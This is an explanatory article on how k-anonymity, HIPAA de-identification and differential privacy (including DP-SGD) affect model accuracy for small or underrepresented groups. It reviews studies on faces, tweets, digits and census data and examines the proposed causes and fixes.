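# How Privacy Protections in Training Data Affect Model Accuracy for Underrepresented Groups

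## What privacy protections do to data about small groups

Many hospitals, census bureaus, insurers and technology companies alter their detailed records about people before publishing them or training machine-learning models on them, so that outsiders cannot learn what is true of any one person. The methods fall into three families. K-anonymity deletes or blurs details until every record looks the same as several others. De-identification removes names, dates, places and other identifiers. Differential privacy adds random noise to whatever an analyst computes from the data. Each method reduces accuracy somewhat, often most for small groups, whose records are the easiest to pick out and the hardest to replace. Researchers have measured this loss in image classifiers, hospital records, census tables and language models. In some cases they found none, or found a way to remove it.

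### A record that stands out

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, describe a hypothetical Californian health insurer that runs a contest to predict breast cancer and publishes 1,000 records, a 1% sample of its 100,000 customers. The insurer removes names but keeps birth date, gender, ZIP code and diagnosis. John Doe's employer knows that Doe is a man born on January 2, 1968, lives in Berkeley ZIP code 94720, and has breast cancer, which Doe has told people about. Only one record matches, and it also lists recent failed treatments for stage IV cancer.

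The insurer can argue that the match could be a coincidence, because the file leaves out 99,000 customers and one of them might share Doe's traits. Rocher and colleagues calculated how plausible that is. If a share p of a population of n people has some combination of traits, and one person certainly has it, the chance that nobody else does is (1 − p)^(n−1). Among the insurer's 100,000 customers, that chance is practically zero for a combination that one person in 1,000 has, and 99% for one that one person in 10 million has. Even if two other customers share Doe's traits, the employer's match has a one-in-three chance of being right.

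A few ordinary traits together can identify a person, just as a rare one can. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, using only his gender, ZIP code and birth date. Rocher and colleagues estimated a 77% chance that she had the right man. Also knowing that Weld had five children would have raised the chance to 99.8%.

Doe's record is easy to find because it is unusual, which also makes it valuable for training a model. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples called training data. For each example, the program compares the model's output with the right answer and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Examples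 the model already handles well produce small gradients, but a man with breast cancer is likely to produce a large one in data where nearly all such patients are women. Without that record, nothing in the file would push the model toward recognizing the disease in men, and it may well learn that being male rules the disease out.

The trained model can also expose Doe, even if nobody publishes the file. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model and uses its answers, such as how confident they are, to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. Earlier studies reviewed in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) found that underrepresented groups were in many cases more vulnerable to these attacks. Medical images show a similar pattern. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites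 a large audit in which the risk was concentrated in a small share of patients and grew with the model's capacity.

### k-anonymity

A quasi-identifier is a trait, such as age, race or ZIP code, that does not name anyone but can identify a person when combined with other traits. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) calls a dataset k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. A publisher can achieve this by suppression, which deletes or blanks data that is too rare, or by coarsening, which replaces exact values with broader ones.

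Suppose a clinic wants to release 107 diabetes records with k = 5, where the quasi-identifiers are age band and race. The figures are invented.

| Age | Race | Patients | After suppression | After coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–59 | White | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 40–59 | Black | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 40–59 | Native American | 3 | 0 | 9, with age given as 40–79 |
| 60–79 | White | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 60–79 | Black | 9 | 9 | 9 |
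| 60–79 | Native American | 6 | 6 | included in the 9 above |

Only the three-person cell breaks the rule. Suppression removes under 3% of the clinic's records but a third of its Native American patients, including all those under 60. Coarsening age keeps all nine Native American patients, but a model can no longer learn how the disease changes with age in that group. The clinic could instead merge the three with the twelve Black patients of the same age. This keeps their ages but loses their race, so a model would learn one pattern for both groups, mostly from the Black patients.

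*Implications of Data Anonymization on the Statistical Evidence of Disparity* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) reproduces the privacy rules Texas applies to its hospital discharge data. If fewer than 10 patients share a hospital and a race, the state removes race and ethnicity from their records. Race is therefore missing mostly where a racial group is small, and anyone checking whether a hospital treats that group worse lacks the data to do so.

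The protection is also incomplete. If all five people in a cell have the same diagnosis, an outsider who knows that Doe is in the cell learns Doe's diagnosis. Stricter variants called ℓ-diversity and t-closeness address this by controlling how diagnoses are distributed within each cell. A harder problem is that the publisher has to guess which traits an outsider might know from elsewhere. According to Xu and Zhang, this was the main reason technical research on removing data nearly stopped in the late 2010s. But governments and firms kept using the methods.

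### De-identification under US health law

In the United States the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets out when health data no longer count as personal. It offers two routes. Under Expert Determination, a qualified statistician certifies and documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder works through a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, which eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives in full:

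- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year;
- telephone and fax numbers, email, web and IP addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

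Two items on that list treat rare people differently from common ones. A record may give any age up to 89, but all older ages go into a single category, "90 or older". The data holder must also remove birth years that would reveal such an age. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the example of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, whose birth year is reported as "on or before 1920". A record may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise the data holder must change them to 000. Based on 2000 census figures, this applied to 17 areas, and HHS tells data holders to use newer counts where they exist. A model trained on Safe Harbor data therefore cannot distinguish a patient of 91 from one of 104, or one thinly populated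 area from another in the same state.

Doe's record would keep only his birth year, 1968, and the first three digits of his ZIP code, 947, which would make him much harder to single out. HHS cites estimates that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out over half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. But the list does not name sex, race or diagnosis, so the record would still show a man with breast cancer unless the insurer decided that this combination was itself a unique characteristic.

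Experts have more freedom and may recommend removing a person's record entirely. In one HHS scenario, a dataset contains a single 25-year-old man from some region. Five such men live there, but the expert cannot know this, assumes he is the only one and recommends removing his record. HHS calls this conservative, and it is for privacy, but a model trained on the data loses its only example of such a person, even though the risk of identifying him was lower than the expert assumed. HHS also concedes that the risk left after either method is "not zero" and that de-identification loses information.

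### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) sets a condition on a computation, where k-anonymity sets one on a table. Take two datasets, x and y, that are the same except for one person's data, and a computation M with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

The condition holds in both directions, since x and y can change places. Any result is therefore almost equally likely with or without Doe's record. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how much these probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.5, Doe's participation can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) use ε = 5 for most of their experiments in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which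 practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows, so matching the output against a voter list does not break it. The privacy loss from repeated analyses also adds up predictably, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real systems use values up to 20, where the protection may or may not be meaningful. The final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues, was published in March 2025.

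DP does not stop people from drawing conclusions about Doe that they could have drawn without his record. If a differentially private study finds that men with a certain mutation often get breast cancer, an employer who knows that Doe carries the mutation learns something about his cancer risk, whether or not he took part. DP also does not protect the raw file against theft. Its protection depends on what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers single records and Doe has 30 hospital visits on file, he gets much less protection than the stated epsilon suggests. The inequality that defines DP also sets no requirement for accuracy, for Doe or for anyone else.

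To protect privacy when publishing the number of people in a group, an analyst can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Randorithms' *Releasing Counts with Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the variance of this distribution as 2(Δ/ε)², where Δ is the most that one person can change the answer, which is 1 for a count. At ε = 0.5, the variance is 2 × (1/0.5)² = 8, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is √8, or about 2.8 people.

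| True size of group | Typical error | Error as share of group |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.03% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 14% |

The formula does not include group size. For the group of 20, the published figure will fall between about 14 and 26 95% of the time. For the three patients in the clinic's smallest cell, it will be negative about 11% of the time. An agency that rounds negative counts up to zero raises its small counts on average, and Near and Darais found that this bias grows as epsilon shrinks.

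A plain count at a fixed epsilon does not need more noise for a small group, since each member already has the same guarantee as everyone else. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the final guidelines, said in a NIST news release that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise, but in this case the extra noise would strengthen their privacy and make their relative errors even larger. *Open problem*, a research note on group counts, raises the possibility of adding more noise to the counts for large groups instead, which would improve those groups' privacy without noticeably harming their figures but would not make the small groups' counts more accurate.

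DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately, follows the same logic. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and then adds noise. Suleymanov and colleagues found that differential privacy reliably made membership inference harder. They also found that accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups but fell nearly to the level of random guessing for others, often the underrepresented ones.

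### Which groups, and which gap

"Underrepresented" has three meanings in this research. It can describe a demographic group with few records, such as Native American patients at the clinic. It can also describe a rare class, which is a label that few examples have, such as an uncommon diagnosis. The third meaning is a rare kind of input, whoever it comes from, such as a face in an unusual pose or a sentence in an uncommon dialect. Doe is underrepresented in all three senses.

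Studies of small groups compare very different kinds of groups. Demelius and colleagues compare men with women in three datasets, people with and without vision difficulty in a fourth, and faces with and without eyeglasses in a set of celebrity photographs. In a set of handwritten digits, they remove about 90% of the 8s and compare the rest with the 2s. The remaining 8s are unusual only in number, whereas a small demographic group may also differ from the majority in how an illness appears or how carefully clinics kept its records. Success on the 8s is therefore weak evidence that a fix would work for patients. Group size is also not the only factor. Demelius and colleagues cite work in which the larger group lost more accuracy because its examples produced larger gradients.

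The usual measure is the accuracy gap, the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 majority patients (95%) and 16 of 20 minority patients (80%), a gap of 15 percentage points. If training with privacy protections lowers the minority result to 10 of 20 and leaves the majority result unchanged, the gap triples to 45 points, while overall accuracy falls only from 94.7% to 94.1%.

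With only 20 minority patients in the test set, each patient's result changes the group's accuracy by 5 points, so small accuracy gaps in small groups can be due to chance.

An accuracy gap between groups does not by itself show that privacy caused it. Near and Darais trained classifiers with DP on US census data and found that they predicted people's type of housing much better for the majority race than for all other races combined, at every epsilon on the plot. The plot includes no classifier trained without privacy, so it does not show how much of the gap already existed. As a statistical term, disparate impact means the part of the gap that the privacy method adds by reducing accuracy more for one group than for another. Lawyers use the phrase differently, and Suleymanov and colleagues use it for a ratio between groups' rates of favorable predictions.

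Other fairness measures compare how often a model gives each group a favorable answer, or how often it misses true cases in each group. Different measures can give different results. On Adult, a standard income-prediction dataset, Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

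## Face, tweet and digit classifiers trained with differential privacy

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. They trained models with and without DP-SGD on faces, tweets, wildlife photographs, Reddit posts and handwritten digits, and compared how much accuracy each group lost. The private models usually lost more accuracy on groups with less training data. Later researchers repeated the digit experiment and found an even larger loss, but they disagree about the cause.

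### How DP-SGD trains a model

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard form of the algorithm. They considered a simpler route, which is to train a model normally and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody can usually say how far one record can change those parameters, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. DP-SGD instead limits each record's influence at every step of training:

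1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length S. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the gradient (3, 4) has norm 5. With S = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every entry of the sum, and divide by the batch size. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = zS, where z is the noise multiplier.
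5. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction that the result indicates will reduce the error, then start again.

Clipping ensures that John Doe's record changes the sum of the gradients by at most S. Without this limit, his gradient could be any size, and no fixed amount of noise would conceal it. Noise in proportion to S is then added, because someone who knew every other example in the batch could otherwise work out Doe's gradient by subtraction.

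Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up the total. Much of Abadi and colleagues' contribution was a tighter bound on that total. For 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, with z = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method gave an epsilon of 9.34, while theirs gave 1.26.

Step 3 clips gradients longer than S to length S and leaves shorter ones unchanged. With S = 1, a gradient of norm 100 shrinks to a hundredth of its length. The examples that a model handles worst tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most, even though none of the five steps refers to groups.

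### Faces, tweets, wildlife and Reddit posts

In the first face experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs by gender. The training set held 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, with the 500 balanced by gender. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public image collection, so that earlier training used none of the privacy budget. The private model lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces than on the lighter-skinned ones.

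The two groups of faces also came from different collections. The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a set of Flickr photographs, and the darker-skinned ones from UTKFace. In their reply to reviewers, *Author Response for Submission 8969* (2019), Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that Diversity in Faces labels some lighter-skinned people as dark-skinned. Using UTKFace avoided the bad labels, but differences between the collections in lighting, framing or image quality may account for some of the accuracy loss. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. With that few images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

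In a second face experiment, on predicting age, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 60,000 images from Diversity in Faces alone and split them into 72 groups by age, gender and skin color. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most for the groups that the ordinary model already classified worst, a pattern they call "the poor become poorer." Using a single collection avoids mixing two, but the experiment relies on skin-color labels that they had found unreliable.

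In the tweet experiment, models classified posts as positive or negative, using 60,000 posts in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. After two days of training with an epsilon below 10, the private model still lagged behind the ordinary one. To make the task easier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a special emoji to 90% of the tweets, with the emoji depending on the tweet's sentiment and dialect. They then trained private models at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. All the models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private ones lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one on the African-American English tweets.

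A model could get most of these tweets right by learning what the emoji meant, without learning anything about how people write. The emoji for positive African-American English tweets would have appeared in about 450 training examples, and the one for positive Standard American English tweets in about 27,000. The result is good evidence that DP-SGD makes a rare signal harder to learn, but weak evidence about dialect.

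For the wildlife experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images, to sort them into eight broad classes. The largest class, birds, had 20,574 images, and the smallest, ray-finned fish, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones, except for reptiles, a fairly small class on which both models did well. The network's size limited batches to 32 images, so fish appeared less than once per batch on average. Private training took about four days instead of eight hours, so they ran it in full with only one combination of settings.

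The model in the Reddit experiment had to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 users. It was trained with federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends back only the changes. A server clips each participant's changes, averages them and adds noise. Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without differential privacy, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary. It did worse than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as well for users with large vocabularies, and much better for users with tiny ones. Many users in the last group posted mostly emoji and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that is trivial to predict. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' introduction describes the result as a loss for users with bigger vocabularies, which fits the users with 500 to 1,000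 words but not those with large vocabularies.

This experiment also used very little noise. When S was 10, one participant could move the average by at most 0.1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, or 1% of that. In the digit experiment, the noise was 80% of one image's maximum influence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that epsilon exceeded their target of 10 for the Reddit models, and with noise this small the guarantee would provide little privacy.

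The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In its published summary of the reviews, NeurIPS (2019) called the finding important but urged the researchers to claim only what their experiments supported. The results showed a conflict between some kinds of private training and some kinds of fairness, but did not prove that all differentially private learning has a disparate impact. NeurIPS also asked for a new title. The researchers kept the old one, although their abstract does specify DP-SGD.

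### Handwritten digits

The digit experiment is the best controlled of these experiments because only the number of examples differs between the groups. MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, about 6,000 for each digit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reduced the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. They chose the 8 because their ordinary model misclassified it most often, and they compared it with the 2, which the model rarely confused with the 8. They trained a network of 431,000 parameters for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, with batches of 256, S = 1 and z = 0.8. This gave ε = 6.23.

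Accuracy on the 8s fell from 97% with ordinary training to 77% with DP-SGD, while accuracy on the 2s fell from 99% to 98%. The experiments also tested clipping and noise separately, and measured the size of the gradients for the 8s before clipping.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Average gradient norm for 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
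| Noise only | 93% | high at first, then a quick fall |
| Both (DP-SGD) | 77% | up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs |

Either measure alone lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the two together lowered it by 20. Neither alone gives a differential privacy guarantee, so the models trained with only one, which reached 93% accuracy, are useful only for finding the cause of the drop.

The combination of clipping and noise could do so much more damage because the noise is large relative to the clipped gradients of the 8s. A random batch of 256 contains on average about 2.3 images of an 8 (256 × 500 / 54,649) and about 28 images of each full class. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a norm of 1, so even if all the gradients in a class pointed the same way, the 8s could add only 2.3 to the sum and a full class 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The signal is therefore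 at most about 3 times the noise for the 8s and 35 times the noise for a full class. Real gradients never line up perfectly, so the actual ratios are lower.

Without clipping, the gradients for the 8s had norms above 20, so 2.3 of them could add 47 to the sum, and noise of 0.8 hardly matters. Without noise, the 8s' contribution is small but nothing obscures it. In their reply to the reviewers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues accordingly describe clipping alone as slowing the learning, much as a lower learning rate would. (The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step.)

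This arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that it caused the 20-point loss, because signal builds up over many steps faster than noise does. If the direction that helps the 8s stayed constant, the signal from the 500 8s could add up to 500 over an epoch of about 213 steps. The noise, which partly cancels out, would reach only about 0.8 × √213, or 12, so the model should learn the 8s easily. But that direction changes as the parameters move, and the other nine digits pull on the same parameters much more strongly. Only an experiment can show how much of the signal survives.

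Training for longer did not close the accuracy gap between the 8s and the full classes. Larger batches narrowed it but raised epsilon. At every epsilon tested, the gap was at least 20 points for private models and under 3 points for ordinary ones. With only 50 training images of 8s, the private model could not learn the digit at all while epsilon stayed below 10.

Two other groups ran versions of the same experiment. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) copied the setup closely. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) used a different network and a training set in which about 1% of the images were 8s.

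| Study | Epsilon | 8s, ordinary | 8s, DP-SGD | 2s, ordinary | 2s, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 6.23 | 97% | 77% | 99% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| Esipova and colleagues | 5.90 | 84.3% | 26.3% | 98.0% | 89.0% |

All three found a much larger loss on the 8s than on the 2s, but its size ranged from 20 points to 68. Xu and colleagues used the same batch size, clipping limit, noise multiplier and number of epochs as the original. One setting they changed was the learning rate, from 0.05 to 0.01. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had told reviewers that the learning rate affects accuracy but not fairness, and the rerun makes that hard to believe. The size of the loss therefore depends as much on the training choices as on DP-SGD, and retuning can shrink it considerably.

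The 8s may also exaggerate the effect because, unlike a demographic group, they are a whole class. When a class is rare, a model can score well overall by seldom predicting it. Darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier are also rare, but they have the same two labels as other faces, so much of what the model learns from the majority can carry over to them.

### Group size and gradient size

Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested how scarce a group has to be before private training harms its accuracy. They trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity photographs and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%, which is 30 photographs. Half the people in every version were smiling. With men at 30%, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points at both ε = 4.98 and ε = 16.2. With men at 0.1%, it widened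 the gap by 52 points at ε = 4.98 and 19 points at ε = 16.2.

Farrand and colleagues conclude that even small imbalances cause disparate impact, but their results suggest that something else about the photographs of men probably made them harder for a private model to classify. They report that the balance of the data had little effect on the gap until men fell to 0.1%, so a model trained on 300 men had much the same gap as one trained on 9,000. If scarcity had caused the 5-point gap, the gap should have grown well before that point.

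The strictest privacy setting, ε = 1.15, gave an accuracy gap close to that of ordinary training until the most extreme split, but the model was worse for everyone. In the version with 10% men, overall accuracy fell from 91.7% to 71.1%, on a task where guessing gets 50%. The narrow gap was therefore not a success for fairness, and such gaps mean little without the accuracy figures.

Farrand and colleagues suggest that the accuracy gap arises because rare examples have larger gradients, which clipping reduces more. In their account, the gap widens as the model improves on the majority, because more of the minority's examples become outliers. They did not measure the gradients to test this hypothesis.

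Xu and colleagues trained income classifiers on Adult, a US census dataset, and on a Dutch census dataset, and calculated how many percentage points of accuracy each sex lost with DP-SGD. The larger group did not fare better in these data.

| Data | Men | Women | Points lost, men | Points lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
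| Dutch census | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch census, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the first three rows, men lost more accuracy than women, although there were at least as many men. In the full Dutch data, men had the higher accuracy before privacy was added. Under DP-SGD, men's gradients were much larger on average in both full datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that large gradients directly cause the greater loss, and that small group size is one of several things that can produce them. Another is data that is harder for the chosen model to fit.

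They back this with a bound for a single training step. Suppose a group has b examples in the batch. The expected error in the group's average gradient is then at most

S/(bε) + (1/b) · Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − S)

where ε is the budget for that step and the sum runs over the group's examples. The left-hand term comes from noise. It grows as the group shrinks, so in the digit experiment it is about 12 times as large for the 8s as for a full class. The right-hand term is the average length that clipping cuts off, and it can be large for a group of any size.

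Group size still matters more than their discussion of the census data suggests. The last row of the table uses the same task and data source as the row above, but with a third as many women. With that change, women lose nearly three times as much accuracy as men.

### Noise, borderline cases and the direction of the gradient

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, separated the harm from clipping and the harm from noise mathematically. Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. They approximated how much extra loss one step of DP-SGD causes a group a, compared with an ordinary step. Leaving out a clipping term that is usually much smaller, the result is

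extra loss ≈ η⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩ + ½η² · Tr(Hₐ) · s²

Here η is the learning rate, gₐ is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient for everyone, ḡ is the average of the clipped gradients, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point the same way. The clipping term is large when clipping removes movement that would have helped the group.

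In the noise term, Tr(Hₐ) measures curvature, or how fast the group's loss rises when the parameters shift at random. Tran and colleagues show that for a simple linear classifier, this curvature depends on how large the input values are and how close the examples lie to the model's decision boundary, where it is undecided between answers. With two possible answers, the part that depends on closeness to the boundary is 0.5 for an example the model scores at 50–50 and about 0.02 for one it scores at 99–1, so the same noise raises the loss about 25 times as much on the borderline example. A group with many borderline examples therefore loses more than others, even if it is large.

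Tran and colleagues found in their experiments that a group's share of the data was not a main factor. Their theorem about clipping is less help on this point because it assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have, and gives only a sufficient condition for one group to suffer more than another. For two groups of equal size, one group's average gradient must be more than four times as large as the other's. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, it must be about 250 times as large. Hardly any small group would meet that condition, so the theorem does not cover most of them.

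Esipova and colleagues argue that the main problem is the change in the gradient's direction. Clipping preserves the direction of each example's gradient, but it can change the direction of their sum. In an invented example, 28 majority examples have gradients of length 1 pointing east, and two minority examples have gradients of length 14 pointing north. The sum points northeast, so a step in that direction helps both groups. If clipping cuts every gradient to length 1, the sum is 28 east and 2 north, which is only about 4 degrees off due east, so the minority examples have almost no effect on the direction of the step.

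To test this, Esipova and colleagues trained two models without noise to separate clipping's effect on step length from its effect on direction. One took steps of the clipped length in the original direction, and the other took steps of the original length in the clipped direction. The first model reached 93.5% accuracy on the scarce 8s and 99.0% on the 2s, while the second reached 84.1% and 96.8%. Esipova and colleagues reason that a larger learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, whereas steps in a wrong direction add a bias that builds up. They say noise has no preferred direction and tends to cancel out over training.

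The experiment shows that errors in the gradient's direction do more harm than errors in its length. It is weaker evidence that direction errors cause most of the gap under full DP-SGD, because it left out the noise. The two models differed by about 9 points, while in the same paper's main comparison DP-SGD lowered accuracy on the 8s by 58 points. The original digit results also suggest that clipping and noise interact, since clipping alone lowered accuracy by 4 points and adding noise lowered it by another 16. Noise that averages to zero can still do harm when clipping has left only a weak signal.

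Two other results support the misalignment account. On Adult, the condition that Esipova and colleagues derived from direction errors closely tracked the actual difference in harm between the groups, while Tran and colleagues' condition did not indicate any difference. A modified clipping rule that shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, which keeps the direction of their sum, recovered much of the lost accuracy even with added noise.

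### Weak features

Most of these mathematical arguments cover only one training step at a time or assume a simpler loss than neural networks have. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, followed the whole course of training for a small neural network. In their model of the data, every input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing only random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, somewhat as most handwritten 8s have two closed loops and a few have an open top.

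Their bound on a group's error has a part that comes from privacy and does not go away with more training. It is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F)

where γ is the group's share of the data and F is the feature-to-noise ratio, the strength of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the DP noise. Λ is a clipping factor, which is smaller for groups with larger gradients. A group suffers when any of the three is small, so Xu and Chen name three sources of disparate impact: weak features, heavier clipping and scarce data. Because the factors multiply, a group with a tenth of another's share and half its feature-to-noise ratio has 20 times the privacy error, if clipping affects both alike. This would explain how men in the census data and 8s in the digit data could both lose out for different reasons.

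Tran and colleagues' finding that groups with larger input values tend to lose more could mislead, because in Xu and Chen's bound a stronger feature helps a group on balance, even though it also brings heavier clipping. The two results are compatible if the effect of a large input depends on what makes it large. A cluttered background increases the gradient without helping the model identify anything, whereas a clear, strong feature helps more than the extra clipping hurts. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, reach a compatible result with a similar network, finding that clipping and noise together keep it from memorizing the details of unusual examples.

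Xu and Chen's tests on real images only partly support the theory. At ε = 3, they put a border around each image and shrank it back to its original size, so that the object took up less of the picture. When the border reached 75%, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. But smaller objects are harder for any model to recognize, and the comparison includes no model trained without privacy, so it is unclear how much of the fall DP-SGD caused. Xu and Chen also note that larger networks may learn in more complicated ways than the two-layer network they analyzed.

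## Whether retuning or a changed algorithm closes the gap

Across three versions of the digit experiment, accuracy on the scarce 8s fell by 20 to 68 points, which suggests that part of the accuracy gap comes from bad training settings that could be fixed without changing the algorithm. Other researchers have since tested that idea, and some have changed the algorithm. Better settings nearly always made private models more accurate, but only sometimes removed the extra harm to the worse-off group. Changed algorithms helped most on image data, where the gap was widest, but the gap there was still larger than with ordinary training.

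### Settings borrowed from ordinary training

Before training a network, engineers choose its hyperparameters, which include its size, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and, for DP-SGD, the clipping limit. They usually do this by training many versions and keeping the best. Most early studies of DP-SGD took settings that suited ordinary training and then added clipping and noise. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the private model much worse than it needs to be, and that comparing it with the ordinary model can mislead researchers about fairness.

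They used five datasets about people. Adult and ACS Income are used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, ACS Employment whether someone has a job, LSAC whether a law student passes the bar exam, and COMPAS whether an offender is re-arrested. On each, they trained an ordinary model with the best settings they could find, a private model with those same settings, and a private model with settings chosen for private training. They grouped people by sex and race together, which made some groups very small, and measured the gap in AUC between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

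| Data | AUC, ordinary | AUC, reused settings | AUC, retuned | Gap, ordinary | Gap, reused settings | Gap, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ACS Income | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| ACS Employment | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| LSAC | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

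Retuning recovered nearly all of the lost AUC except on LSAC. The retuned private model had a smaller gap than the ordinary model on ACS Income, ACS Employment and COMPAS, but a larger gap on Adult and LSAC. The model with reused settings did badly even though it trained at ε = 27, which requires far less noise than the ε = 5 used in the retuned model's final run. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise may keep a model from fitting quirks of its training data, which could help small groups, but they did not test this.

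The gap between the highest and lowest values across many small groups is unstable. On Adult, the retuned model's gap had a standard deviation of 0.06 across ten training runs, so the improvement from 0.22 to 0.18 may be chance. Another measure, which compares error rates, was exactly 0.80 in all ten runs, probably because one group had only a handful of relevant people in the test set.

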